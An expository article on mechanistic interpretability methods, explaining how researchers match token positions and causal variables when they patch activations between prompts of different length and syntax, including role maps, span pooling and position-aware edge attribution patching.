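# Aligning causal variables across prompts of varying length and syntax

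## Why patching needs matching token positions

Activation patching is a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. A researcher copies an activation, a vector of numbers that a language model computes on the way to its output, from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Researchers usually specify the activation by its layer and token position, so the experiment makes sense only if the token at that position plays the same role in both prompts. Prompts built from a single sentence template meet this condition, but most ordinary text does not, because its length and syntax vary. To work with ordinary text, researchers need another rule for matching activations across prompts.

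### The model and two tasks

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2 small, the subject of much early work in this area, is a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. For each token position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of an embedding of the token and an embedding of its position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads carry information between positions by reading from the current and earlier positions and writing to the current one, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

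After a few layers, the vector at a position holds more than the identity of its token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the vector at the second "John" can also encode that the name has appeared before.

That sentence is the standard example of indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The correct continuation is "Mary", which a short algorithm can produce by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues labelled the important tokens by role, with IO for the indirect object, S1 and S2 for the first and second mention of the subject, and END for the last token. They generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples,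 the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56 logits.

The other recurring task in this literature is Greater-Than, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should give more probability to two-digit endings above 41. The score is the total probability on valid endings minus the total on invalid ones, and GPT-2 small reaches 81.7%. All prompts come from one template, with 120 possible nouns. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "1741" into "17" and "41" but keeps some common years, such as 1700, as single tokens. Hanna and colleagues excluded these single-token years so that the model could produce its answers as they occur in normal text, which also made every start year two tokens long.

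### What a patch measures

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with factual recall. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. This is the source prompt. Then run it on the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried something about the landmark. A full experiment repeats this over many layers, positions and components. (Names for the altered prompt vary. Heimersheim and Nanda write "destination", and *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, has "target".)

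A common measure is the logit difference, LD, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it as

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the source behaviour.

Patching an activation from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when a later component needs two inputs at once, because restoring only one input does not bring the behaviour back, while corrupting either one breaks it.

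Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making that prompt, adding random noise to the embeddings of key tokens and swapping those tokens for similar ones of equal sequence length. They recommend the equal-length swap because noise seemed to push the model into states that don't occur in normal use. With noise, one head known to help with indirect object identification appeared harmful.

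### Causal variables, circuits and faithfulness

A patch becomes evidence about an algorithm once the researcher states what the copied activation represents. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) supplies the theory. The researcher specifies a high-level algorithm, whose quantities are the causal variables, and an alignment, which assigns each variable its own set of activations in the network and leaves the rest unassigned. The researcher then makes the same intervention on the algorithm and on the network.

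The worked example is a task on two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The algorithm has one variable for "first pair equal" and one for "second pair equal". On the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. On the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair differs. Copying the source value of "first pair equal" into the base run makes both pairs count as different, so the algorithm's answer changes to True. The alignment passes this test if copying the values of the four neurons assigned to "first pair equal" also changes the network's answer to True. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

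In that small network, each shape always enters through the same two neurons, so the location of "first pair equal" is the same for every input. A language model has activations at every layer and every position, and the position that could hold "the repeated name" changes with the wording. An alignment of that variable to "layer 8, position 10" therefore applies only to prompts where position 10 plays the right role.

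Circuits raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A network can be treated as a graph in which the nodes are components and each edge connects one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers believe carries out a task. Wang and colleagues describe the 26 attention heads in their circuit by role: some act at S2 and attend to S1, others act at END and steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

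To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, overwriting those activations with averages or with values from a counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is how well the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour. The circuit of Wang and colleagues came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, or 87% of its performance. Hanna and colleagues recovered 89.5% of the probability difference on Greater-Than. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, subtract a baseline first:

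$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it matches the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model, though scores can fall outside that range. Percentages from different formulas are not directly comparable.

### Copying position 5 to position 5

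Two of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates differ only in their opening words, "Then," and "After the lunch,". With names filled in, the first gives a 15-token base prompt whose correct next word is "Mary", and the second gives a 17-token source prompt whose correct next word is "Tom".

| Position | Base token | Role | Source token | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Then | | After | |
| 2 | , | | the | |
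| 3 | John | S1 | lunch | |
| 4 | and | | , | |
| 5 | Mary | IO | Alice | S1 |
| 6 | went | | and | |
| 7 | to | | Tom | IO |
| 8 | the | | went | |
| 9 | store | | to | |
| 10 | . | | the | |
| 11 | John | S2 | store | |
| 12 | gave | | . | |
| 13 | a | | Alice | S2 |
| 14 | drink | | gave | |
| 15 | to | END | a | |
| 16 | | | drink | |
| 17 | | | to | END |

Suppose we hypothesize that an early layer holds the causal variable "indirect object" at the indirect object's own token, position 5 of the base. Giving the base the source's value would change the algorithm's answer from "Mary" to "Tom". But copying position 5 to position 5 inserts the vector for "Alice", the subject of the source sentence. In an early layer, this is close to editing the base to read "Then, John and Alice went to the store. John gave a drink to", and a model that does the task well will answer "Alice". A researcher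 scoring for "Tom" would record a failure, even though the model may hold the variable where the hypothesis puts it. The correct patch copies the vector at source position 7 to base position 5.

The errors in other rows are harder to interpret. At position 11, the patch gives the second mention of the subject the vector for "store". At position 15, where the base model makes its prediction, the patch inserts a state from the middle of "gave a drink", where the next word should be an object, not a name.

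Equal length does not guarantee a match either. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" have the same number of tokens, but position 2 is the indirect object in one and the subject in the other. This swap is an error in an experiment that is not about position, but Wang and colleagues used it deliberately to reverse the information about the subject's position without changing the subject's name.

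### Matching within a pair and adding up over examples

Researchers face two separate problems when matching token positions. The first, within-pair matching, is deciding which source position corresponds to which base position. The second, aggregation, is deciding which positions in different examples should share a score when averaging results over a dataset.

Many datasets avoid the problem of matching positions within a pair by keeping both prompts the same length. Hanna and colleagues change only the last two digits of the start year, to "01". *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models use the form of drug names, keeps only sets of prompts whose versions all have the same token length; 168 sets remain after that filter and another for signal strength. This requirement rules out some experiments. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how models recover from corrupted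 input, the patching experiments cover replaced and misspelled words but leave out dropped words and inserted distractors, because those change the token count.

Where lengths do differ, researchers have used several workarounds, and they are not equally safe:

- **Padding.** *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes adding padding tokens within each segment until the lengths agree. Padding can itself change the model's answer, so the study discards samples whose absolute logit difference exceeds 5 afterwards.
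- **Truncation.** *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, cuts the source activations to the base's length and copies index to index. Once two responses diverge in wording, this repeats the error in the table above.
- **Shifting.** In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) the two runs differ only by a learned prefix of m tokens, so token i in one corresponds to token i + m in the other. The match is exact, because the text after the prefix is identical.
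- **Interpolation.** *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) relies on heavily formatted prompts with section markers such as TASK and CONSTRAINT. The markers serve as anchors, and a token a third of the way through a section maps to the token a third of the way through its counterpart. This finds the right section, but the right token within it only approximately.

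None of these solves the problem of averaging effects across templates. Suppose we pair a prompt from each of the two templates in the table with a copy in which only the names change. Token positions then match within each pair, with 15 tokens per prompt in one and 17 in the other. But an average effect "at position 5" over the two pairs still mixes the indirect object of one sentence with the subject of the other.

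Wang and colleagues met this problem when computing average activations for their ablations. A position's grammatical role varies across their templates, so they averaged only over prompts from the same template, and they chose names, places and objects one token long so that positions would match across those prompts. Rai and colleagues likewise build prompt pairs of equal token length so that position-aligned patching is well defined. They then average each edge's score over all examples. Edges in their graph are not tied to positions, so the averaged scores do not show differences between positions.

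### Full, partial and no alignment

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways earlier work tracked position across a dataset. One is full alignment, where every prompt comes from the same template and each position has one meaning. Greater-Than prompts are a clear example. They all have twelve tokens, which start with "The" and the noun, include the two halves of the start year, and end with the century, so a researcher can average the scores at each position. Full alignment depends on the tokeniser as well as the template. Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so no token represents the last two digits, and the model got 0.0% of the Greater-Than prompts right.

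Under partial alignment, only certain roles recur across prompts. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues chose five single tokens by hand: IO, S1, the token after S1, S2 and END. Researchers can then compare "the effect at S2" across all 15 templates, wherever S2 falls. However, the other tokens have no counterparts, and somebody has to know the task well enough to choose the roles. Later methods address one of these limitations. Some use schemas to divide the whole prompt into labelled spans, and others learn from data which tokens to match.

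Many automatic circuit searches use no alignment. They either sum each edge's score over positions or make one decision about the edge for the whole prompt. ACDC, a widely used search that prunes a network's edges, does the latter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) acknowledges that each edge in its own ACDC circuits gets a single keep-or-prune decision across all token positions. Such a position-agnostic circuit can be found on prompts of any length, provided each base and source still match, but it cannot record that a head matters only at S2.

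## Roles assigned by hand to single tokens

The simplest way to handle mismatched positions is for a researcher to choose the tokens that matter for a task, assign each a role, and find the token with that role in every prompt. The researcher then patches between tokens that share a role instead of tokens that share an index. The practice goes back to two 2022 papers, one on indirect objects and one on factual recall, and later benchmarks and linguistic studies use versions of it.

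### The role map

A role map is a function that takes a prompt and a role and returns a token index. Write $\rho_r(x)$ for the index of role r in prompt x, and $h^{\ell}_i(x)$ for the activation at layer ℓ and position i when the model runs on x. With base prompt b and source prompt s, the role-matched patch is

$$h^{\ell}_{\rho_r(b)}(b) \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{\rho_r(s)}(s)$$

For the two sentences in the earlier table, the role map returns position 5 for IO in the base and position 7 in the source, which gives the correct patch. The same map also makes it possible to average the effects at IO across many prompts, even when IO's position varies.

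Researchers seldom need to write down the map from roles to tokens, because the program that generates prompts from templates also determines where each name goes. For text that wasn't generated by a program, someone has to label the tokens or write code to find them.

Using a role map adds an assumption, namely that tokens with the same role hold the same causal variable at the same layer. The roles come from a person's understanding of the task, and the network may keep the variable elsewhere. (The copied vector may also carry traces of its old index, which is a separate problem.)

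### Five roles for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues chose five roles (IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and END). S1+1, the token after the first mention of the subject, is unusual among them. They included it because GPT-2 small uses it to detect the repeated name. Some heads copy information about the subject onto this token, and other heads, active at S2, attend to it. S1+1 has no fixed grammatical identity. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave" it is "and", while in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave" it is "went".

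These roles let Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a set of head-role pairs. To test the circuit, they keep each head's output only at the roles it is paired with and replace it everywhere else, so a head paired only with END is ablated at S2. The replacement values are averages over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging removes information about which name repeats but keeps whatever is constant across the prompts, such as the presence of a name at a given position.

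The averages have to come from one template at a time because different templates hold different things constant. The roles determine which activations to keep, and the template averages replace the rest. A sentence from a newspaper could have an IO, an S1 and an S2, but there would be no other sentences from the same template to average over. Researchers can therefore use the role map to describe the circuit without referring to a template, but they still need a template to test it.

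The test is also sensitive to details that look minor. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-ran it on the same circuit under different conditions. The original averages used about seven prompts per template, and faithfulness rose steadily as Miller and colleagues enlarged that set. Faithfulness was higher for prompts that name the subject first than for those that name the indirect object first. It was consistently lower when they ablated at every token position instead of following the roles. It also varied widely between individual prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50%.

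Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit defined at particular tokens at those same tokens. That seems right, but it means that scores from role-specific tests and from tests over all positions measure different things, even when the components are the same.

### The last token of the subject

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, noise added to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens damages the prediction. The third run repeats the second but restores one vector, at one layer and token, to its value from the first. Because all three runs use the same text, their tokens match by position, and Meng and colleagues needed roles only to average results across prompts.

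Averaging is harder because subjects differ in length and appear at different places in the sentence. Meng and colleagues grouped vectors by kind of token, including the last token of the subject and the last token of the prompt. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at earlier subject tokens had much less effect.

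This is plausibly because each token in a GPT model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first position with access to the complete name. Meng and colleagues built their editing method on the same role. They represent a subject with a vector, which they compute by averaging the activation at the subject's last token over several texts, each with a different short random prefix before the subject. The token therefore has the same role at different indices. Without the prefixes, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

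Meng and colleagues show some of the exceptions that the average hides. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows". For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", it is "Mitsubishi", and restoring the vector at "Electric" has little effect. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mainly on "Madame". In cases like these, the role map returns the correct token for the role, but the information is at a different token.

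The last token of an entity's name has nonetheless become a standard location for the entity's representation. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for methods that try to isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, from its other attributes. A typical test patches from the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city" into the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of". If the patch works, the model answers "Asia". Cities alone have 150 prompt templates, some of them fragments of JSON, and other prompts come from Wikipedia, so no single token index would work for all of them.

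In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues intervene only at the last token of the entity, in each of the 32 layers of Llama2-7B. The tokeniser splits "Paris", for example, so they patch the piece "is". They call this choice a simplification for establishing baselines and expect the best methods to use other tokens as well, because an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. RAVEL scores therefore compare methods at one chosen site, and a low score could be due to the site rather than the method.

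The pattern also appears in newer kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. When noise was added to the whole subject, all four models showed an early site at the last subject token. Models of this type usually let tokens attend in both directions, so the pattern cannot be fully explained by the last subject token being the first place where the complete name is available.

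Some roles depend on the answer as well as the wording. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes multiple-choice questions in which the position of the correct option's token changes with the length of the question. Entrants can supply a rule that selects the vector separately for each prompt. The benchmark's baselines try a few manually chosen tokens, here the letter of the correct option and the last token of the prompt, and keep the best-scoring one at each layer. To find the letter of the correct option, the role map needs the right answer. A successful patch at that letter is evidence that the variable is located there, but it does not show how the model determined which option to use. Later methods learn which token to use instead.

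### Named slots in linguistic studies

Recent studies of grammar in language models use named slots in a sentence plan as their roles. They combine these with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a causal variable in part of an activation instead of copying all of it. In the one-dimensional version, training finds a direction a, a vector of length 1, and the patch is

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + \left(h_s \cdot a - h_b \cdot a\right)a$$

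where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source vectors at the chosen role. The patch replaces the base's component along a with the source's and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Training adjusts a until the patched model tends to give the source's answer, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied this to sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Their patches are meant to turn one expectation into the other. They fitted seven constructions to a single template. Four of them appear below, with a slash between the two members of each pair.

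| Construction | Prefix | Filler | NC | Article | NP | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know | who / that | | the | man | liked |
| Main question | | Who / (empty) | did | the | man | like |
| Cleft | It was | the boy / clear | that | the | man | liked |
| Topicalization | Actually, | the boy / (empty) | | the | man | liked |

The verb is the sixth word of "I know who the man liked", the fifth of "Who did the man like" and the eighth of "It was the boy that the man liked". Named slots make these positions comparable. Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction at every layer for each slot from the filler onwards, in three models of the Pythia family, and then tested directions from one construction on the others. In the single-clause sentences, transfer exceeded both control tasks at every slot. The comparison assumes that slots with the same name correspond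 across constructions, and strong transfer gives that assumption some support. Weak transfer could mean either different mechanisms or badly matched slots.

A year later, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to fifteen languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. A slot such as the first noun phrase covers different amounts of text in different languages. English has "The man", Italian has "L'uomo", and Bulgarian has one word with the article as a suffix. Where a slot contains several tokens, the researchers intervene on a pooled representation of the whole span.

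The simplest form of pooling is an average. For a span S of n tokens,

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} h_i$$

and one way to write a change back into the model is to add the same vector to every token in the span, which shifts the average by that vector. Two spans of different lengths can then exchange information without any pairing of their individual tokens. The price is the assumption that the variable belongs to the span as a whole. Averaging discards the order of the tokens and dilutes anything that only one of them carries. A signal present at one token in four has a quarter of its original size in the average.

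French raises the opposite difficulty because "que" and "il" contract to "qu'il", which can be a single token, so two slots of the plan fall on the same token. Boguraev and colleagues evaluate the interventions for both slots there. This keeps French in the comparison, but if both interventions work, the experiment has not separated a variable belonging to "que" from one belonging to "il".

### Where the roles stop fitting

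Besides pooling, researchers have two ways of handling names that span several tokens. One is to exclude them, as Wang and colleagues did. Mueller and colleagues do the same for that task by requiring names that are one token long in every model. Researchers who do this assume that results for short, common names carry over to the rest. Sometimes they must also exclude whole models. Mueller and colleagues leave Gemma and Qwen out of their arithmetic circuits because those models give each digit its own token. The other way is to take the last token, on the assumption that the information has gathered there by the layer in question, but this assumption fails for "Mitsubishi Electric".

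**Missing roles.** In the table above, the main question and the topicalized sentence each have a partner with no filler. A role map has no index to return for the empty slot, although it still matches the later slots correctly. Word order can cause a similar problem. German and Dutch put the verb of an embedded clause at the end, so Boguraev and colleagues drop the verb slot for those two languages in the filler-gap task and analyse it in the other five. The 15 templates for indirect objects would also have missing roles if the role list included the gift and the place, because "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to" contains neither.

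Skipping a role in prompts that lack it means the averages for different roles come from different sets of prompts. A difference in effect between two roles may then partly reflect which prompts each average includes.

A role map can match the right tokens and still transfer something unexpected, because a vector may encode how the other roles are arranged. Wang and colleagues studied a group of heads whose outputs at END steer later heads away from the repeated name, based partly on the name itself and partly on where it first occurred. They replaced these outputs with outputs from the same sentence with its first two names swapped. The END position and the repeated name matched across the two prompts, but the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. Using source prompts with random names in the original order lowered the difference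 only to 2.45.

A researcher testing the variable "the repeated name" across both orders would therefore measure a mixture of two effects. The role-matched patch is interpretable only if the variable's encoding does not depend on the order of the names, or if the high-level algorithm has a separate variable for position. Sentence length is less of a problem in this case, since patching from prompts with a longer opening, which changes the token's index, left the logit difference almost unchanged at 3.57.

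**Extra mentions.** Ordinary text can also contain tokens that matter to the task but have no assigned role. Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" into prompts in which John gives something to Mary, so that the indirect object occurs twice. GPT-2 small predicted the subject over the indirect object in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the usual ones. The rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors. The heads that normally attend from END to S2 also attended to the second "Mary". They note that their analysis does not cover this pattern, which occurs neither in their task prompts nor in the prompts used to compute their averages.

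### Information on unnamed tokens and null results

Information can also move to a token that looks irrelevant. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a small model that completes the documentation of a Python function. The function's definition lists its arguments, for example "load, size, files, last", and the documentation describes them one per line in the same order. After the lines for "load" and "size", the model should predict "files". Heimersheim and Janiak label the tokens, including punctuation, by role.

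To predict "files", the model needs to know that it follows "size" in the definition. They traced this by replacing the earlier arguments in the definition with random words and patching the resulting activations into the normal run, one layer and position at a time. The four layers are numbered from 0:

- Before layer 1, the important vector is the one at "size" itself.
- After layer 1, it is mainly the vector at the comma after "size", although "size" still has some effect.
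- After layer 2, it is the vector at "files".
- After layer 3, only the position that makes the prediction matters.

A researcher who had named only the arguments would have missed the comma. Patching only "size", just before layer 3, would have had no effect, even though the vector there almost certainly still contains the word. Earlier heads have already copied it elsewhere, so the rest of the model no longer uses it at that position.

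Suppose the role map found the right tokens, base and source differ in the variable, and the patch replaced the whole residual stream vector at a named token, but the output did not change. This null result shows only that the model's answer on those prompts does not depend on that vector, at that layer, for the value of the variable. The vector may still encode the variable, and the model may still compute it.

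Redundancy weakens the conclusion further. If two tokens both carry the variable, as "size" and its comma do after layer 1, replacing one can leave the variable intact in the other. Heads can also substitute for one another. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the remaining name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

DAS can also give a null result because training missed a direction that exists, or because the variable needs more than the one dimension allowed. A null result from replacing the whole vector is therefore stronger evidence than one from a learned direction at the same token. A null result from a pooled span may occur because one informative token was averaged with several uninformative ones.

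Patching several named tokens together can separate some of these cases. If the joint patch succeeds where each single patch failed, the variable is probably redundant or spread out. If the joint patch also fails, the unnamed tokens are the next to check. Patching every position in turn would test them directly, but this requires prompts whose positions already match. Heimersheim and Janiak could find the comma because they changed only the argument names. Their role labels would work on functions of other lengths, but they needed a fixed template to discover which roles to label.

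## Scoring the edges of a circuit separately at each position

Assigning roles by hand requires knowing which tokens matter. An automatic search could avoid this by testing every edge in the network at every position, but patching them one by one is slow because each patch needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each would have to be patched at every position. Automatic methods therefore usually estimate the effect of a patch instead of carrying it out.

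### A linear estimate of each edge's effect

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. Take an edge from component u to component v. The researcher runs the model on the base prompt x and on the source prompt, and records u's output in each run, $z_u$ and $z_u^*$. A backward pass on the base prompt then gives the gradient of the metric M (the logit difference, for example) with respect to v's input. This gradient is the rate at which M changes as each number in that input changes. The edge's score is

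$$g(e) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

If the patch would change two numbers in u's output by 2 and −1, and the gradients for those numbers are 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. EAP predicts that patching the edge would raise the logit difference by 0.7. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge on a pair of prompts.

The prediction assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the base activation and the source activation, which is often false. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with direct patching in the small docstring model, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP overstated effects by a factor of about two. Even so, EAP's highest-scoring edges matched circuits from earlier studies better than ACDC's edges did, averaged over three tasks. The variant EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), reduces the error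 by averaging gradients taken at several points between the two inputs.

### What goes wrong when scores are summed over positions

The formula above applies at a single token position, where u writes to the residual stream and v reads from it. A twelve-token prompt therefore gives twelve scores for the same edge, and the researcher has to decide whether to combine them.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) separates positions only when the prompts follow a template. Its circuits consist of features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network finds and that people can often interpret. For templated prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", the paper treats the same feature at two positions as two nodes and averages each node's effect over examples. For text without a template, it sums each feature's effects over all positions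 before averaging over examples, so the feature appears in the circuit only once. It treats edges the same way.

Because the estimates are linear, an edge's scores across positions sum to the predicted effect of patching that edge at every position at once. But the sum can be a poor guide to which edges matter at particular positions, as these invented scores show.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
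|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Edge A has the two strongest effects in the table but the lowest sum, because its effects have opposite signs. This cancellation can make a search miss an important edge. Edge C has the highest sum, although none of its effects is larger than 2. Haklay and colleagues call this overestimation, because many small effects outrank one large one. Taking absolute values before summing moves A to the top but leaves C above B.

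Haklay and colleagues measured both problems for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they compared two rankings of the edges. For the first, they summed absolute scores over positions and examples. For the second, they summed signed scores over positions within each example before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared the first ranking with one that used only the largest absolute score in each example. As controls, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, which shows how much a ranking varies by chance.

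| Edges compared | Cancellation: difference | Control | Overestimation: difference | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Each percentage is the share of edges in one top list that are missing from the other. The top 1% contains about 325 edges, so a difference of 17.1% means that about 55 of them are missing from the other list. The lists differ most among the highest-ranked edges, which are the most likely to enter a small circuit. These comparisons show that the choice of aggregation affects the ranking, but they don't test either ranking against direct patching.

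Cancellation also occurs in other models, and its extent probably depends on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports position-by-position EAP-IG scores for five Pythia models on a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. Summing signed scores over positions lost 7–13% of the total absolute score. Most of the total, 64–74%, was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which left less at other positions to cancel. The 7–13% figure measures lost score, while the percentages for GPT-2 small measure changes in ranking, so they can't be compared directly.

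### Edges that cross positions

Keeping a separate score for each position avoids both problems but requires a larger graph. Each component becomes a set of nodes, one per token position. Most edges still connect nodes at the same position, and EAP can score them as before. Its formula cannot score the movement of information between positions, which happens inside attention heads. For example, when a head active at S2 attends to S1, information about the first "John" reaches the second. A position-agnostic graph represents the head as a single node, so it has no edge for this step.

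Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), the method of Haklay and colleagues, adds edges for these steps. At each position t, a head computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query with the keys at the current and earlier positions to decide how much to attend to each, and then takes a weighted average of their values:

$$z_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j, \qquad a_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots, \frac{q_t \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

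Here $z_t$ is the head's output, $a_{tj}$ is the weight on position $j$, $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $W_O$ is a matrix that maps the average into the residual stream. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

An earlier position t′ can affect the output at t through three edges. PEAP scores each by replacing one quantity with its value from the source prompt and recomputing the head's output:

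- **Value.** Replace $v_{t'}$. The attention weights stay the same, but the head collects different information from position t′.
- **Key.** Replace $k_{t'}$. The match between the query and position t′ changes, and the softmax then adjusts the weights on all positions.
- **Query.** Replace $q_t$, but only where the head compares it with $k_{t'}$. The comparisons with other keys use the original query, so the effect belongs to this pair of positions.

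If $z_t^*$ is the recomputed output, the edge's score is

$$(z_t^* - z_t)^\top \nabla_{z_t} M(x)$$

Suppose that each vector is a single number and that a head at position 3 puts a weight of 0.8 on position 1 and 0.1 on each of positions 2 and 3. The value is 5 at position 1 and 0 at the other two. Let $W_O$ be 1 and the gradient at the head's output be 0.5.

| Replaced | Weight on position 1 | Value at position 1 | Head's output | Score |
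|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 | |
| Value | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Key | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Query | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −0.75 |

In this example, replacing the value or the key does about the same damage, but for different reasons. The head still attends to the right position when given the source value but reads the wrong information there, whereas the source key makes it attend mostly to other positions.

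Recomputing the head also avoids a weakness of gradients. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) showed that linear estimates can miss important queries and keys when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all the weight is on one position. Suppose that weight is 0.999, and that a key from the source prompt would lower the position's score, before the softmax, by 10. The gradient is so small that a linear estimate predicts the weight would fall only to about 0.99, when it would actually fall to about 0.04. Kramár and colleagues therefore recomputed the softmax and used a linear estimate for the rest of the network. They scored individual nodes at each position this way but did not build circuits from the scores.

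PEAP still relies on a linear estimate for everything after the head, which may cause substantial error. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinear behaviour downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. For components whose estimates look unreliable, they add a second-order term, which requires one more backward pass. They tested this correction on components rather than on PEAP's edges.

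### Building a connected circuit

Syed and colleagues form a circuit by keeping the k edges with the highest absolute scores. This can leave pieces that do not connect the input to the output. Haklay and colleagues instead adapt a greedy search from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which works backwards from the answer:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits node at the final token position.
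2. Among all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the highest absolute score. If the node it comes from is new, add that node too.
3. Repeat until the circuit has the chosen number of edges.
4. Remove any node, along with its edges, that has no path back to a token embedding.

PEAP's attention edges let the search move to an earlier position. For example, it might go from the logits to a head at END, then to S2, then to S1.

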